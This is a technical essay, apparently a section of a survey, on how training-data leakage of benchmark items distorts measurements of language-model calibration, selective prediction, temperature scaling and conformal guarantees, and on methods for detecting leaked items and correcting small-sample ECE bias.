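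Low-coverage results often rest on very few answers, which makes them even more sensitive to leaked items. Luo and colleagues chose thresholds for 75% accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and then applied them to 1,273 test questions. The model trained for calibration answered 1.4% of these with an accuracy of 72.2%, which corresponds to 13 right answers out of 18. If it had also answered five leaked questions correctly with high confidence, its score would have risen to 18 out of 23, or 78%, and it would have appeared to meet the target.

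Leaked items can also hide a known weakness of sample agreement. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) measured semantic entropy, which is zero when all of a model's sampled answers have the same meaning. For Qwen3-4B on trivia questions, it had a respectable AUROC of 0.844. But many answers, both right and wrong, had zero entropy, and no threshold can separate tied answers. Such ties create a risk floor, a level below which the risk can't fall unless the model abstains on nearly every question. On biomedical questions, Phillips and colleagues found that entropy-based scores for Ministral 8B couldn't bring the risk down to 15% at any useful coverage.

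If a model repeats memorised answers consistently, leaked items will join the group tied for the highest confidence. Suppose that group has 100 clean items with 15 errors. Adding 200 leaked items with 2 errors would lower the apparent error floor from 15% to 5.7%, but the floor on new questions would stay at 15%.

### Leaked items without higher confidence

Leakage can add right answers without placing them at the top of the confidence ranking. A model's stated confidence may barely change when a question leaks, and a partly memorised answer can be right but have a low token probability.

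Suppose a test has 700 clean items and 300 leaked ones. Confidence is useful on the clean items, where the model is right 90% of the time on the high-confidence half and 50% of the time on the low-confidence half. The model answers every leaked item correctly. In one version of the example, its confidence on the leaked items is split evenly between the same two levels. In the other, it has only partly memorised the leaked items, so it is less confident on them than on any clean item.

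| Items | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.738 | 0.161 | 0.111 |
| Pooled, leaked items split between the two levels | 0.711 | 0.113 | 0.089 |
| Pooled, leaked items ranked last | 0.458 | 0.188 | 0.164 |

When the leaked items are ranked last, every score looks worse, and AUROC falls below chance even though confidence works well on new questions. Risk peaks at 30% when the model has answered all the clean items, and falls to 21% as it adds the leaked ones. An evaluator might therefore reject a useful confidence signal.

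When the leaked items are split between the two confidence levels, AUROC falls because half of the leaked right answers have low confidence, while AURC and excess AURC improve because the extra right answers lower the risk at every coverage. Contamination can therefore make the model look better or worse at selective prediction, depending on which score the evaluator reports.

### Evidence from mixed tests

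The closest measured evidence comes from tests that mix familiar and unfamiliar questions. In an early study, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, an older language model, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They then tested it on an equal mix of new SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other sets, including trivia and news.

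At the same confidence, the model's accuracy differed between the two kinds of question. At 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on the others. With a single threshold, the model therefore withheld many right answers to familiar questions and gave wrong answers to unfamiliar ones. To keep accuracy at 80%, it could answer only 48% of the mixed test.

Kamath and colleagues also trained a separate program to predict the model's errors from its probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. The program raised coverage to 56% at the same accuracy, while an ideal ranking would have allowed 75%. When the test contained only SQuAD or only unfamiliar questions, the program did barely better than the model's confidence. Mixing the two kinds of question therefore caused much of the ranking problem. Mixing leaked and unleaked items has the same effect when the model's confidence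 on the leaked items is too low for its accuracy on them.

*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested small Qwen2.5 models on finding names in financial text. On text like the training data, answering only the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence cut the risk from 34.3% to below 2%. On moderately different text, abstaining cut the risk from 58.8% to 15–25% at low coverage. On the least familiar text, the models made errors in about 95% of sentences, and no confidence signal separated out a usefully large set of correct ones. If an evaluator mixed equal amounts of the most and least familiar text, and the high-confidence familiar sentences ranked first, the pooled test would show a risk below 2% at 20% coverage, even though a user with only unfamiliar text would get no such benefit.

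Pooling questions from different sets can also reverse the ranking of two confidence methods. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) compared methods on four sets of questions involving images and audio. For answers from the model MiniCPM, asking for the probability that an answer was correct gave a pooled AUROC of 0.698, against 0.650 for a score based on the written reasoning. When AUROC was averaged over the four sets, the reasoning score was slightly ahead, at 0.660 against 0.656. Stated confidence was higher on the sets where the model did better, which raised its pooled AUROC without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones within each set.

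Sampling several answers to each question and comparing only those removes differences between questions. All the answers to a question share its exposure, so a signal that reflects only familiarity with the question would have an AUROC of 0.5. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports this within-question AUROC for three methods of detecting wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, one method's score fell noticeably further from its pooled value than the others' did. But within-question AUROC measures how well a method chooses between answers to the same question, and selective prediction also requires choosing which questions to answer.

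A model that answers more accurately can look better at abstaining. To separate the two abilities, *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained to abstain with the original models using a threshold on semantic entropy. It holds coverage equal and splits the difference in risk between better answers and better choices of what to withhold. On average, about 84% of the questions that either approach withheld were ones the original model had got wrong. The trained models' remaining advantage came from answering more accurately. Leakage could produce the same advantage on a test by supplying answers, without making a model any better at recognising its errors.

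Domain shift is only an analogy for leakage. The familiar questions in Kamath and colleagues' study came from the same source as the training data, but the model had not seen them before. The unfamiliar questions also differed from the familiar ones in style and difficulty, whereas leaked and clean items often come from the same benchmark.

*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied suspected leakage more directly and found no stable effect. The researchers labelled public questions by contamination risk, based on their wording and how well known they were, and tested nine open models that could answer or abstain. Matching high-risk and low-risk questions on topic, type and benchmark category left only ten in each group. In this comparison, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B was 10 percentage points less accurate on the high-risk questions, but it was 42 points more accurate on them when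 the researchers matched on benchmark category alone. The labels don't establish which questions leaked, and the comparison covered only accuracy, not confidence or abstention.

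## What goes wrong when confidence is recalibrated on leaked data

Developers often adjust a model's confidence after training, using a rule fitted on questions with known answers. If those questions leaked into the training data, the rule reflects how often the model recalls answers, but developers then apply it to new questions that the model has to work out. The leak therefore changes the confidence that users see, whereas a leaked test set only makes the score misleading.

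### Temperature scaling step by step

The most popular rule, temperature scaling, has a single adjustable number, the temperature T. A developer uses it as follows.

1. Run the model on a fitting set of labelled questions and record its internal score zₖ for each answer option k.
2. Divide every score by T and convert the results into probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

3. Choose the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on the correct answers.
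4. Apply the same T to every later question.

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. The order of the options doesn't change, so accuracy doesn't either. Sampling temperature has the same effect on the probabilities, but users usually set it by hand.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found temperature scaling surprisingly effective. It cut one image classifier's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. They fitted the temperature on images kept out of training and assumed these came from the same distribution as the test images.

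Minimising cross-entropy can repair a model even when its training already minimised cross-entropy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) suggest in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this may be because a large network can overfit its training data, while a rule with one parameter is unlikely to overfit the fitting set. The repair therefore depends on fitting the rule to data that the network hasn't already fitted.

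### Temperatures fitted on leaked questions

Suppose a model answers two-option questions with a confidence of 0.95 every time. The scores of the two options differ by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.944. Cross-entropy is lowest when the new confidence equals the accuracy a on the fitting set, so the best temperature is

$$T = \frac{2.944}{\ln\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

The model is right on 75% of clean questions and 99% of leaked ones. The table shows how the result changes with the share of the fitting set that is leaked.

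| Leaked share of fitting set | Accuracy on fitting set | Temperature | New confidence | Confidence minus accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 2.68 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.774 | 2.39 | 0.774 | +0.024 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 1.55 | 0.87 | +0.12 |
| 83% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | +0.20 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.99 | +0.24 |

Before recalibration, the model was overconfident by 0.20 on new questions. Recalibrating on the half-leaked fitting set removes only 0.08 of that. When 83% of the set is leaked, recalibration has no effect, and above that it makes the model more overconfident. Recalibrating on the fully leaked set raises cross-entropy on new questions from 0.79 to 1.16, whereas the correct temperature would have lowered it to 0.56. After that recalibration, a hospital could raise its confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.98 and still let every answer through, although a quarter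 of them are wrong.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the model gets every fitting question right, cross-entropy keeps falling as the temperature T approaches zero, which pushes every confidence towards 1. They mention a small fitting set as the likely cause of a perfect score, but memorisation can also produce one on a large set. For example, Morosini and colleagues' SGD network correctly classified all its training images and 75.2% of its test images. Fitting a temperature on the training images would drive its confidence to 1 and raise its test ECE from 0.081 to 0.248.

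One safeguard that Mattei and Loureiro describe is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that recalibration can never raise confidence. In the example, this would leave the gap for the fully leaked set at 0.20 instead of 0.24. It wouldn't change the result for the half-leaked set, where the temperature is above 1 but still too low.

The error is smaller when the model is more confident on leaked questions than on clean ones. In example A, the model had a confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.72 on 700 clean questions, and a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.99 on 300 leaked questions. If these were two-option questions, the best single temperature for the mixture would be about 1.86. Confidence on the clean questions would fall to 0.79, which is still 0.07 above accuracy.

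Isotonic regression, a more flexible rule, would do even better on these items. It fits a rising step function from the old confidence to the observed accuracy, so it can adjust the two confidence levels separately. It would correctly map 0.92 to 0.72, but it would also map 0.98 to 0.99, a figure that comes entirely from leaked items. If the model gave a new question a confidence of 0.98, the user would see 0.99 regardless of the model's real accuracy on such questions.

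### Why a test on the same pool reports success

A careful developer splits a benchmark at random, fits the temperature on one half and measures ECE on the other. If half the benchmark leaked, so did about half of each part. In the example, the model's accuracy on the test half and its confidence after recalibration are both 0.87. ECE falls from 0.08 to 0, but the model is still overconfident by 0.12 on new questions. The same would happen at every leaked share in the table, including the fully leaked case, where recalibration made the model worse.

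Fitting the temperature on one half of the benchmark and testing it on the other guards against overfitting to the first half, but it can't correct for the model having seen both halves in training. Adding more questions from the same benchmark only makes the estimate of the wrong temperature more precise. A small clean set would be more useful. With 200 clean questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 3 percentage points, whereas a half-leaked set of any size biases it by 12 points.

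### Trained confidence predictors and abstention thresholds

Some developers train a separate program to predict whether an answer is right. Phillips and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a correctness probe, on a language model's internal activity as the model processed each question. On trivia questions, the probe separated Qwen3-4B's right and wrong answers better than semantic entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.888 compared with 0.844.

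On a partly leaked fitting set, such a probe could get a good AUROC just by ranking leaked questions above clean ones, which doesn't help on new questions. With the accuracies from the temperature example, it would learn to assign a confidence of 0.99 to leaked questions and 0.75 to clean ones. Its confidence on new questions could still be correct on average if it scored them as clean. But it would assign 0.99 to any new question that resembled the benchmark closely enough to be scored as leaked.

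Phillips and colleagues report a milder version of this problem in their own method. They used a second classifier to combine the probe's output with entropy, and trained it on the same questions as the probe. The second classifier was therefore trained on probe predictions that were better than they would be on new questions. They acknowledge a mild optimistic bias, which they reduced but didn't eliminate with strong regularisation (a penalty on extreme weights).

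Abstention thresholds also need fitting. Phillips and colleagues choose the most permissive threshold that keeps the error rate on answered held-out questions within a target. Suppose the target is 10%, and on new questions the model is right 85% of the time at high confidence and 65% at low confidence. On leaked questions, it is right 99% of the time at both levels. If half the held-out set leaked, the measured error rate at high confidence is 8%, so the developer lets the model give those answers. Users then see an error rate of 15%. On a clean held-out set, neither confidence level would have met the target.

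To test a threshold, Phillips and colleagues measure the difference between the target and actual error rates, averaged over targets from 5% to 30%. This tests the error rate promised to users more directly than ECE does. On questions from the same leaked pool, though, the threshold in the example would produce an error rate only 2 points below its target.

### Where leakage breaks conformal guarantees

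Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one answer with a confidence. It guarantees that the set contains the right answer at least a chosen fraction of the time, such as 90%, which is stronger than a measured error rate. The literature calls this "coverage", a term that has a different meaning in selective prediction. The survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) stresses that the guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the data distribution or the type of model. It only needs the data to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering the items wouldn't change their joint probability.

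The procedure starts with a score for how poorly an answer matches a question, such as 1 minus the model's probability for that answer. The developer computes this score for the correct answer to each fitting question. With 99 fitting questions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the set includes every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

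The proof takes three steps.

1. Hold the model's training data fixed. The 99 fitting scores and the score of the new question's correct answer are then exchangeable, as *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) sets out.
2. Exchangeable scores are equally likely to fall in any order, so the new score has a 1% chance of taking each of the 100 places in the ranking. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this uniform ranking as central to the method.
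3. The new score is at or below the threshold if it takes one of the first 90 places, which has a probability of 90%.

Leakage breaks the first step because the training data includes the leaked fitting questions but not the new one, so training has lowered only the leaked questions' scores. Swapping a leaked question with the new one would therefore change the joint probability. As a result, the new question's score lands near the top of the ranking too often, and the prediction set misses the right answer more than 10% of the time.

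*Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformalized Generative Models* (2025) limits how bad this can get. If the target error rate is α, and the fitting set has n_new clean items and n_leaked leaked ones, the actual error rate is at most

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{n_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{leaked}} + 1}{n_{\text{new}} + 1}$$

In the worst case, all leaked items have low scores. Out of 1,000 fitting items, about 100 have scores above the threshold. If 500 items leaked, those 100 are all clean and make up 20% of the clean items, so the guaranteed maximum error rate doubles from 10% to 20%. With 100 leaked items it rises only to 11.1%, but with 900 it rises to 99%, which guarantees almost nothing. The paper concludes that conformal prediction is somewhat robust to leakage unless the leaked share is large, but notes that fresh data is hard to ensure for models trained on most of the internet.

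As more of the fitting set leaks, the actual error can stay within the target and then jump. In the two-option example, the model gives its chosen answer 0.95 and the other 0.05. On a clean fitting set it is wrong 25% of the time, so a 90% guarantee requires every set to include both options, which makes the sets safe but useless. The sets stay the same until 62.5% of the fitting questions have leaked. Above that share, the model gets fewer than 10% of the fitting questions wrong, so the sets shrink to one answer each and miss the right one on 25% of new questions.

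Many methods for language models use the same kind of guarantee. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) lists versions for multiple-choice questions, abstention and the factual accuracy of longer texts. It also lists conformal risk control, which limits the average of a chosen loss instead of the rate of missed answers. All of these methods assume exchangeable data, so a leaked fitting set undermines their guarantees.

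The guarantees for ordinary recalibration also assume clean data. Rossellini and colleagues proved that isotonic regression brings the largest calibration error over any range of confidence close to zero as the fitting set grows. Their proof treats the model as fixed and the fitting data as independent draws from the distribution the model will be used on. If the model was trained on the fitting questions, it depends on them, and the proof no longer applies. They also show that Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to a model's scores, can fail to calibrate a model even with unlimited clean data.

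Experiments can confirm a conformal guarantee without revealing leakage. *ConU* (2024) introduces a conformal method for language models and tests it on random splits of four datasets, with one part for fitting and ten for testing. Random splitting makes the fitting and test sets exchangeable even if every question leaked. The guarantee would then hold on the test set, but it would apply only to more questions from the same leaked pool.

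### Apparent calibration in older statistics

Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models. *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* (Platt, 1999) introduced Platt scaling for support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by as wide a margin as possible. Training places many examples exactly at the edge of the margin, where the classifier's output is 1. New examples rarely land exactly there, so a curve fitted on the training outputs describes a pattern that new data won't have. Platt proposed either holding out 30% of the data to fit the curve, or splitting the data into three parts and fitting the curve on predictions for each part from a classifier trained on the other two.

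*Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) describes an extreme case in which boosted decision trees, which combine many small classifiers, separate their training examples perfectly. Isotonic regression fitted on those examples would then output only 0 or 1. When fitted on predictions for examples the trees had not seen, both isotonic regression and Platt scaling worked well, reducing cross-entropy by about 21% on average across eight problems. Calibration helped even when the fitting sets were very small.

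Platt scaling also softens its targets to avoid extreme probabilities. With N positive examples, the target for each is (N + 1)/(N + 2) instead of 1. This helps when N is small, but if a developer fitted it on 1,000 correctly recalled answers, the target would still be about 0.999.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they predict patients' risks from a few hundred records. They use the term "apparent calibration" for a model's calibration on the patients used to fit it. A common measure is the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when its predictions are too extreme. Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to a 1958 test by the statistician David Cox, which uses this slope and is still common in medical research. For two options, the slope is 1/T when fitted without an intercept. In the example, it would be 0.37 on clean questions and 1.56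 on leaked ones, so the leaked questions would make an overconfident model look underconfident.

The usual correction uses the bootstrap, which simulates new datasets by resampling the existing one.

1. Fit the model on all n patients and measure its apparent slope on the same patients.
2. Draw n patients at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and about 37% not at all.
3. Fit a new model on this sample, repeating every modelling step.
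4. Measure the new model's slope on its own sample and on the original patients. The difference estimates the optimism.
5. Repeat a few hundred times, average the optimism and subtract it from the apparent slope.

With B repetitions, the corrected slope is

$$S_{\text{corrected}} = S_{\text{apparent}} - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(S_b^{\text{own sample}} - S_b^{\text{original}}\right)$$

If the apparent slope were 1.00 and the refitted models averaged 1.00 on their own samples but 0.85 on the original patients, the corrected slope would be 0.85.

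The third step rules this out for a released language model, because it would require repeating the whole training run hundreds of times with different test questions in the data. An evaluator could resample the benchmark and refit only the temperature, but that wouldn't measure the optimism due to memorisation, because every sample would use the same model, trained on the same leaked questions. With one parameter fitted to a thousand questions, the estimated optimism would be close to zero even if the whole benchmark had leaked.

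Platt's three-part split is more practical when the leak is confined to fine-tuning, which takes much less compute to repeat than pretraining. A developer could fine-tune three versions of the model, each without a different third of the questions, and fit the temperature on each version's answers to the third it wasn't trained on. But if the questions also appeared in pretraining, all three versions would already have been trained on them.

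### Recalibration without labels

If the problem comes from inflated accuracy on the fitting set, a method that never uses the correct answers might avoid it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang et al., 2025) proposes such a method, called DACA. Language models are often reasonably well calibrated after pretraining and become overconfident in fine-tuning, so DACA uses unlabeled questions to choose the temperature that brings the fine-tuned model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's.

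The method uses only questions on which the pretrained and fine-tuned models choose the same answer. When they disagree, the pretrained model's confidence applies to a different answer, and matching it can push the temperature far too high. On a two-option question, every disagreement pushes the temperature towards infinity, because the pretrained model gives the fine-tuned model's answer a probability below 0.5.

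The results were close to those of ordinary temperature scaling, and sometimes better. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, an open model from Google, DACA reduced average ECE across MMLU's subjects from 23.7% to 8.6%, while temperature scaling on small labelled sets reduced it to 9.7%. The method also works with a pretrained model from another family. With the pretrained Gemma-3-12B as the reference, it reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 21.2% to 7.0%.

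Recalibrating without labels doesn't remove the effect of a leak in pretraining, because the leak also raises the pretrained model's confidence. Suppose the fine-tuned model still has a confidence of 0.95 on every question, and the pretrained model gives the same answers with well-calibrated confidences of 0.75 on clean questions and 0.99 on leaked ones. If half the questions leaked, the single confidence that best matches the pretrained model's is the average, 0.87. DACA would set the temperature to 1.55, the same as with labels, and confidence on new questions would again be 0.12 too high.

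Fitting only on questions where two models agree could make this slightly worse, because models that recall the same memorised answer will nearly always agree. If half the questions were leaked, and the models agreed on 99% of those and 80% of the clean ones, the leaked share of the fitting set would rise from 50% to 55%.

DACA should work better when the leak is confined to fine-tuning. The pretrained model was not trained on the leaked questions, so its confidence on them would still be about 0.75 even if the fine-tuned model got 99% right. But the temperature could still be wrong. If fine-tuning had raised confidence on the leaked questions to 0.98, and the fitting set contained only those questions, matching the pretrained model's confidence would require a temperature of 3.54. On new questions, this would lower the fine-tuned model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.70, making it underconfident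 by 5 points.

The main advantage of a label-free method is that a developer can use recent questions from users without paying experts to answer them, which matters most in fields such as medicine. The pretrained model still has to be well calibrated on those questions, and checking that requires some labelled questions that neither model has seen. The pretrained model's own errors also seem to carry over to the recalibrated model. When Luo, Wang and colleagues recalibrated GPT-4o using three pretrained models with ECEs of 9.5%, 7.0% and 4.4%, GPT-4o's resulting ECE was 8.0%, 7.8% and 7.0% respectively.

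## Measuring calibration separately on exposed and unexposed items

An evaluator who suspects leakage can label each benchmark item as leaked or clean and compute calibration for each group. This requires no retraining or new questions, but every item needs a reliable label, and these are scarce. Labeling errors can create a false difference in calibration between the groups or hide a real one.

### Where the labels come from

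When a model's training data is public, an evaluator can search it for runs of consecutive words that also appear in a test question. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared runs of 8, 10, 13 and 20 words and found that searching for runs longer than 8 missed items that raised scores. But short runs also flag many harmless items. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that runs of 8 flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, but that the overlap had virtually no effect on the model's score. This may be because text that overlaps with a question doesn't always reveal the answer, a possibility raised in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

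Most developers keep their training data secret, so evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence, and different kinds can disagree widely. Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8% of them. When they asked six models to fill in masked parts of the same questions, they flagged 72.5% on average. The web search would leave 442 questions in the clean group, and the masking test would leave about 141.

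Membership tests try to infer from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The simplest test flags texts to which the model gives an unusually high probability. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that early results looked good partly because the seen and unseen texts differed in other ways. One popular test set used Wikipedia articles written before 2017 as seen texts and articles written since the start of 2023 as unseen texts. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, identified 94.7% of the seen articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen articles.

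A fairer comparison used a saved copy of a model from partway through training, with texts it had already seen in one set and texts due to come later in the other. Developers shuffle the training data, so the two sets differ only in whether the model has seen them. On Pythia, a family of open models, six published tests for telling the two sets apart had an AUROC between 0.487 and 0.513, where 0.5 is guessing.

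A test that takes much more compute does better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained 128 reference models on random halves of a dataset, so they could compare the loss on a text between models that had and hadn't seen it. AUROC stayed below 0.7 for models that saw each text once. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained it twice on half as much text. Benchmark questions that appear many times in the training data should therefore be easier to detect than questions that appear once. Detection is harder in reasoning models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated such models in a final round of fine-tuning and found that most detectors performed near chance.

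CoDeC, the leakage test in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, uses the effect of adding examples to the prompt.

1. Compute the average log-probability that the model gives to an item's tokens.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front and compute it again.
3. Flag the item if the log-probability fell.
4. Use the share of flagged items as the dataset's score.

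CoDeC scores above 80% suggest contamination. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, though some reach 60%. On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.76 to 0.90 for three simpler tests.

That accuracy applies to whole datasets, not single items. After fine-tuning on some MMLU questions, a model also had high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) reports the same weakness. It tested CoDeC on the training and test portions of four text collections, using four sizes of Pythia. CoDeC flagged all 32 combinations, including the 16 with test portions, which the models hadn't trained on. Across three dataset-level methods and 25 models, only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. CoDeC can therefore suggest that a benchmark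 is suspect, but it can't reliably separate leaked items from clean ones.

A model that has memorised an answer may not need to work it out. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) made models answer maths questions immediately, with no written reasoning. They then compared accuracy on these questions with accuracy on a reference set, in which they had changed the numbers and wording.

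| Model | Questions | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | MATH, in the training data | 49.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | GSM1K, published after training | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | MATH, in the training data | 37.3% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | GSM1K, published after training | 16.0% | 18.3% |

The method clearly separates the seen benchmark from the new one, but a correct immediate answer does not reliably show that the model has seen a particular item. The Qwen model immediately answered 49% of the memorised questions correctly, and 31% of their altered versions. If half of a benchmark had leaked and these rates held, about 39% of the items with correct immediate answers would be clean.

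### LifeEval with and without signs of exposure

LifeEval, the test of predicted ages at death by Michael and colleagues, shows what happens when researchers split a calibration test by exposure. Each question gives a person's sex, an age they have already reached and an allowed error of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years around the model's guess. For a guess k and an allowed error r, the score is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

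where S_i is the probability of surviving to age i from the starting age, and q_i is the probability of dying at that age. Both come from US life tables, so each guess gets an exact probability of success instead of a mark of right or wrong. Even the best possible guesses would average only 56.8%, because lifespans vary so much.

To find exposed responses, Michael and colleagues looked for signs of the tables in the models' written reasoning. A keyword search flagged 75.6% of the 8,261 responses, but many of these only mentioned life expectancy in general terms. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify every response by whether it showed evidence of specific table values: 50.7% showed none, 26.9% weak evidence and 22.3% strong evidence. The next table compares all of each model's responses with those in the "no evidence" group.

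| Model | Responses with no evidence | ECE, all | ECE, no evidence | Mean score, all | Mean score, no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 731 | 0.267 | 0.270 | 53.0% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 709 | 0.124 | 0.130 | 53.3% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o | 706 | 0.085 | 0.084 | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 692 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 483 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 54.0% | 46.4% |
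| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 261 | 0.098 | 0.109 | 53.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 252 | 0.142 | 0.116 | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 238 | 0.185 | 0.093 | 53.5% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 54.4% | 46.7% |
| GPT-o3 | 36 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 54.2% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 53.8% | 42.9% |

Removing the responses that showed signs of exposure raised ECE for seven models and lowered it for four. If exposure explained these changes, it would have improved o3's calibration but made Llama-3.1-70B's much worse.

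Differences in difficulty can explain most of the change in both models' overconfidence. Michael and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B's overconfidence rises by about 8.7 points when a question is 10 points harder, meaning that the best possible guess has a 10-point lower chance of success. The model's mean score was 12.8 points higher on the "no evidence" responses. If that reflects easier questions, its overconfidence should fall by about 11 points, and it fell by 10.7, from 18.5 to 7.8. For o3, overconfidence rises by only 1.9 points per 10 points of difficulty. Its mean score was 12 points lower on the "no evidence" responses, which predicts a rise of about 2.3 points in overconfidence, compared with an actual rise of 3.7. Mean score is only a rough measure of difficulty, but these estimates leave little of the change for exposure to explain.

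The labels may also be wrong, because they depend on what a model wrote in a short explanation. A model that used the tables without quoting them would count as unexposed, and one that made up plausible figures might count as exposed. Michael and colleagues don't report how often the judge was right. The exposure was to the source tables, not to LifeEval's questions and answers. A model still had to turn yearly death rates into a probability, so even a clear result would provide little evidence about memorised answers.

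Comparing models on the same unexposed questions isn't possible either, because only three questions had a "no evidence" verdict for all five reasoning models. Michael and colleagues used the unexposed subset for a more modest check of whether models were still most overconfident on hard questions, and they were.

### Small groups inflate ECE

Splitting a benchmark leaves fewer items in each group, and measured ECE rises as groups shrink, even if calibration stays the same. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives five answers with a confidence of 0.8. It gets exactly four right only 41% of the time. Getting all five or only three right gives a gap of 0.2, and ECE counts both as errors. The average over all outcomes, from five right down to none, is

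$$0.328(0.2) + 0.410(0) + 0.205(0.2) + 0.051(0.4) + 0.006(0.6) + 0.0003(0.8) \approx 0.13$$

If every bin had five such answers, a model whose true ECE is 0 would have an expected ECE of 0.13. The error shrinks with more answers per bin and is much smaller for items the model almost always gets right.

| Items per bin | Expected ECE at 80% accuracy | Expected ECE at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.131 | 0.019 |
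| 20 | 0.070 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.007 |

Memorised items would therefore look better calibrated than clean ones even if both groups were the same size and perfectly calibrated.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes a correction, and *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes how to compute it.

1. For each bin, replace the measured accuracy with a normal distribution centred on it, with variance acc(1 − acc)/n.
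2. Work out the average ECE if the accuracies came from these distributions.
3. Subtract the measured ECE from this average to estimate the bias.
4. Subtract the bias from the measured ECE.

With five answers per bin, this lowers the expected ECE in the example from 0.13 to about 0.06, not to 0. When all five answers are right, the variance in step 1 is zero, so the method leaves the gap of 0.2 uncorrected. This will often happen in bins full of memorised answers.

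The correction works better for a squared version of ECE, which uses the following quantity in each bin:

$$(\mathrm{conf}-\mathrm{acc})^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}(1-\mathrm{acc})}{n-1}$$

The corrected estimate averages exactly zero for a calibrated model whose answers in a bin all have the same confidence, even with five answers. Individual estimates can be slightly negative, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes. The review recommends corrected estimates for testing whether a model is calibrated, because uncorrected ones reject well-calibrated models too often. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a way to calculate a margin of error for the squared calibration error.

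The choice of bins also matters. In simulations based on real image classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found less bias when bins had equal numbers of items than when they had equal widths. The method that worked best on small samples was to keep adding bins as long as accuracy rose from each bin to the next.

A simple safeguard is to compare the clean group with random groups of the same size. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) did this for accuracy by removing as many items at random as were contaminated, and repeating this 100 times. For one of the training mixtures, accuracy on one 300-question test was significantly lower after removing the contaminated items than after removing random ones.

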